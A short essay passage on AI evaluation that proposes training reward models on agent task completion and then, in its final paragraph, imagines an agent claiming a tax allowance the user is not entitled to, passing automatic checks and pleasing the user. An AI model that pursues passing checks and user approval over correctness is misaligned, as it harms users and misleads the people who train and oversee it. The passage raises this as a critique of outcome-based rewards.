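Besides votes, Arena is also looking at factuality and whether AI agents complete their tasks. *DualEval* already combines preference scores with benchmark results, but only to rank chatbots, not to train them.

Task completion could supply better training labels than votes on answers. When an agent edits files or books a trip, a passing test suite or a confirmed reservation is evidence that it succeeded. A reward model trained on completed and failed sessions would learn from the outcome as well as from how the reply read.

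How well task completion tracks correctness depends largely on who decides that a task is complete. In DSArena's comparisons, both agents had usually delivered a finished report, and the disagreements were about whether the analysis was sound. Suppose an agent fills in a tax return and claims an allowance that the user isn't entitled to. If the form passes every automatic check and the user is pleased with it, the session will count as a success, and the reward model will learn from it long before the tax office finds the error.
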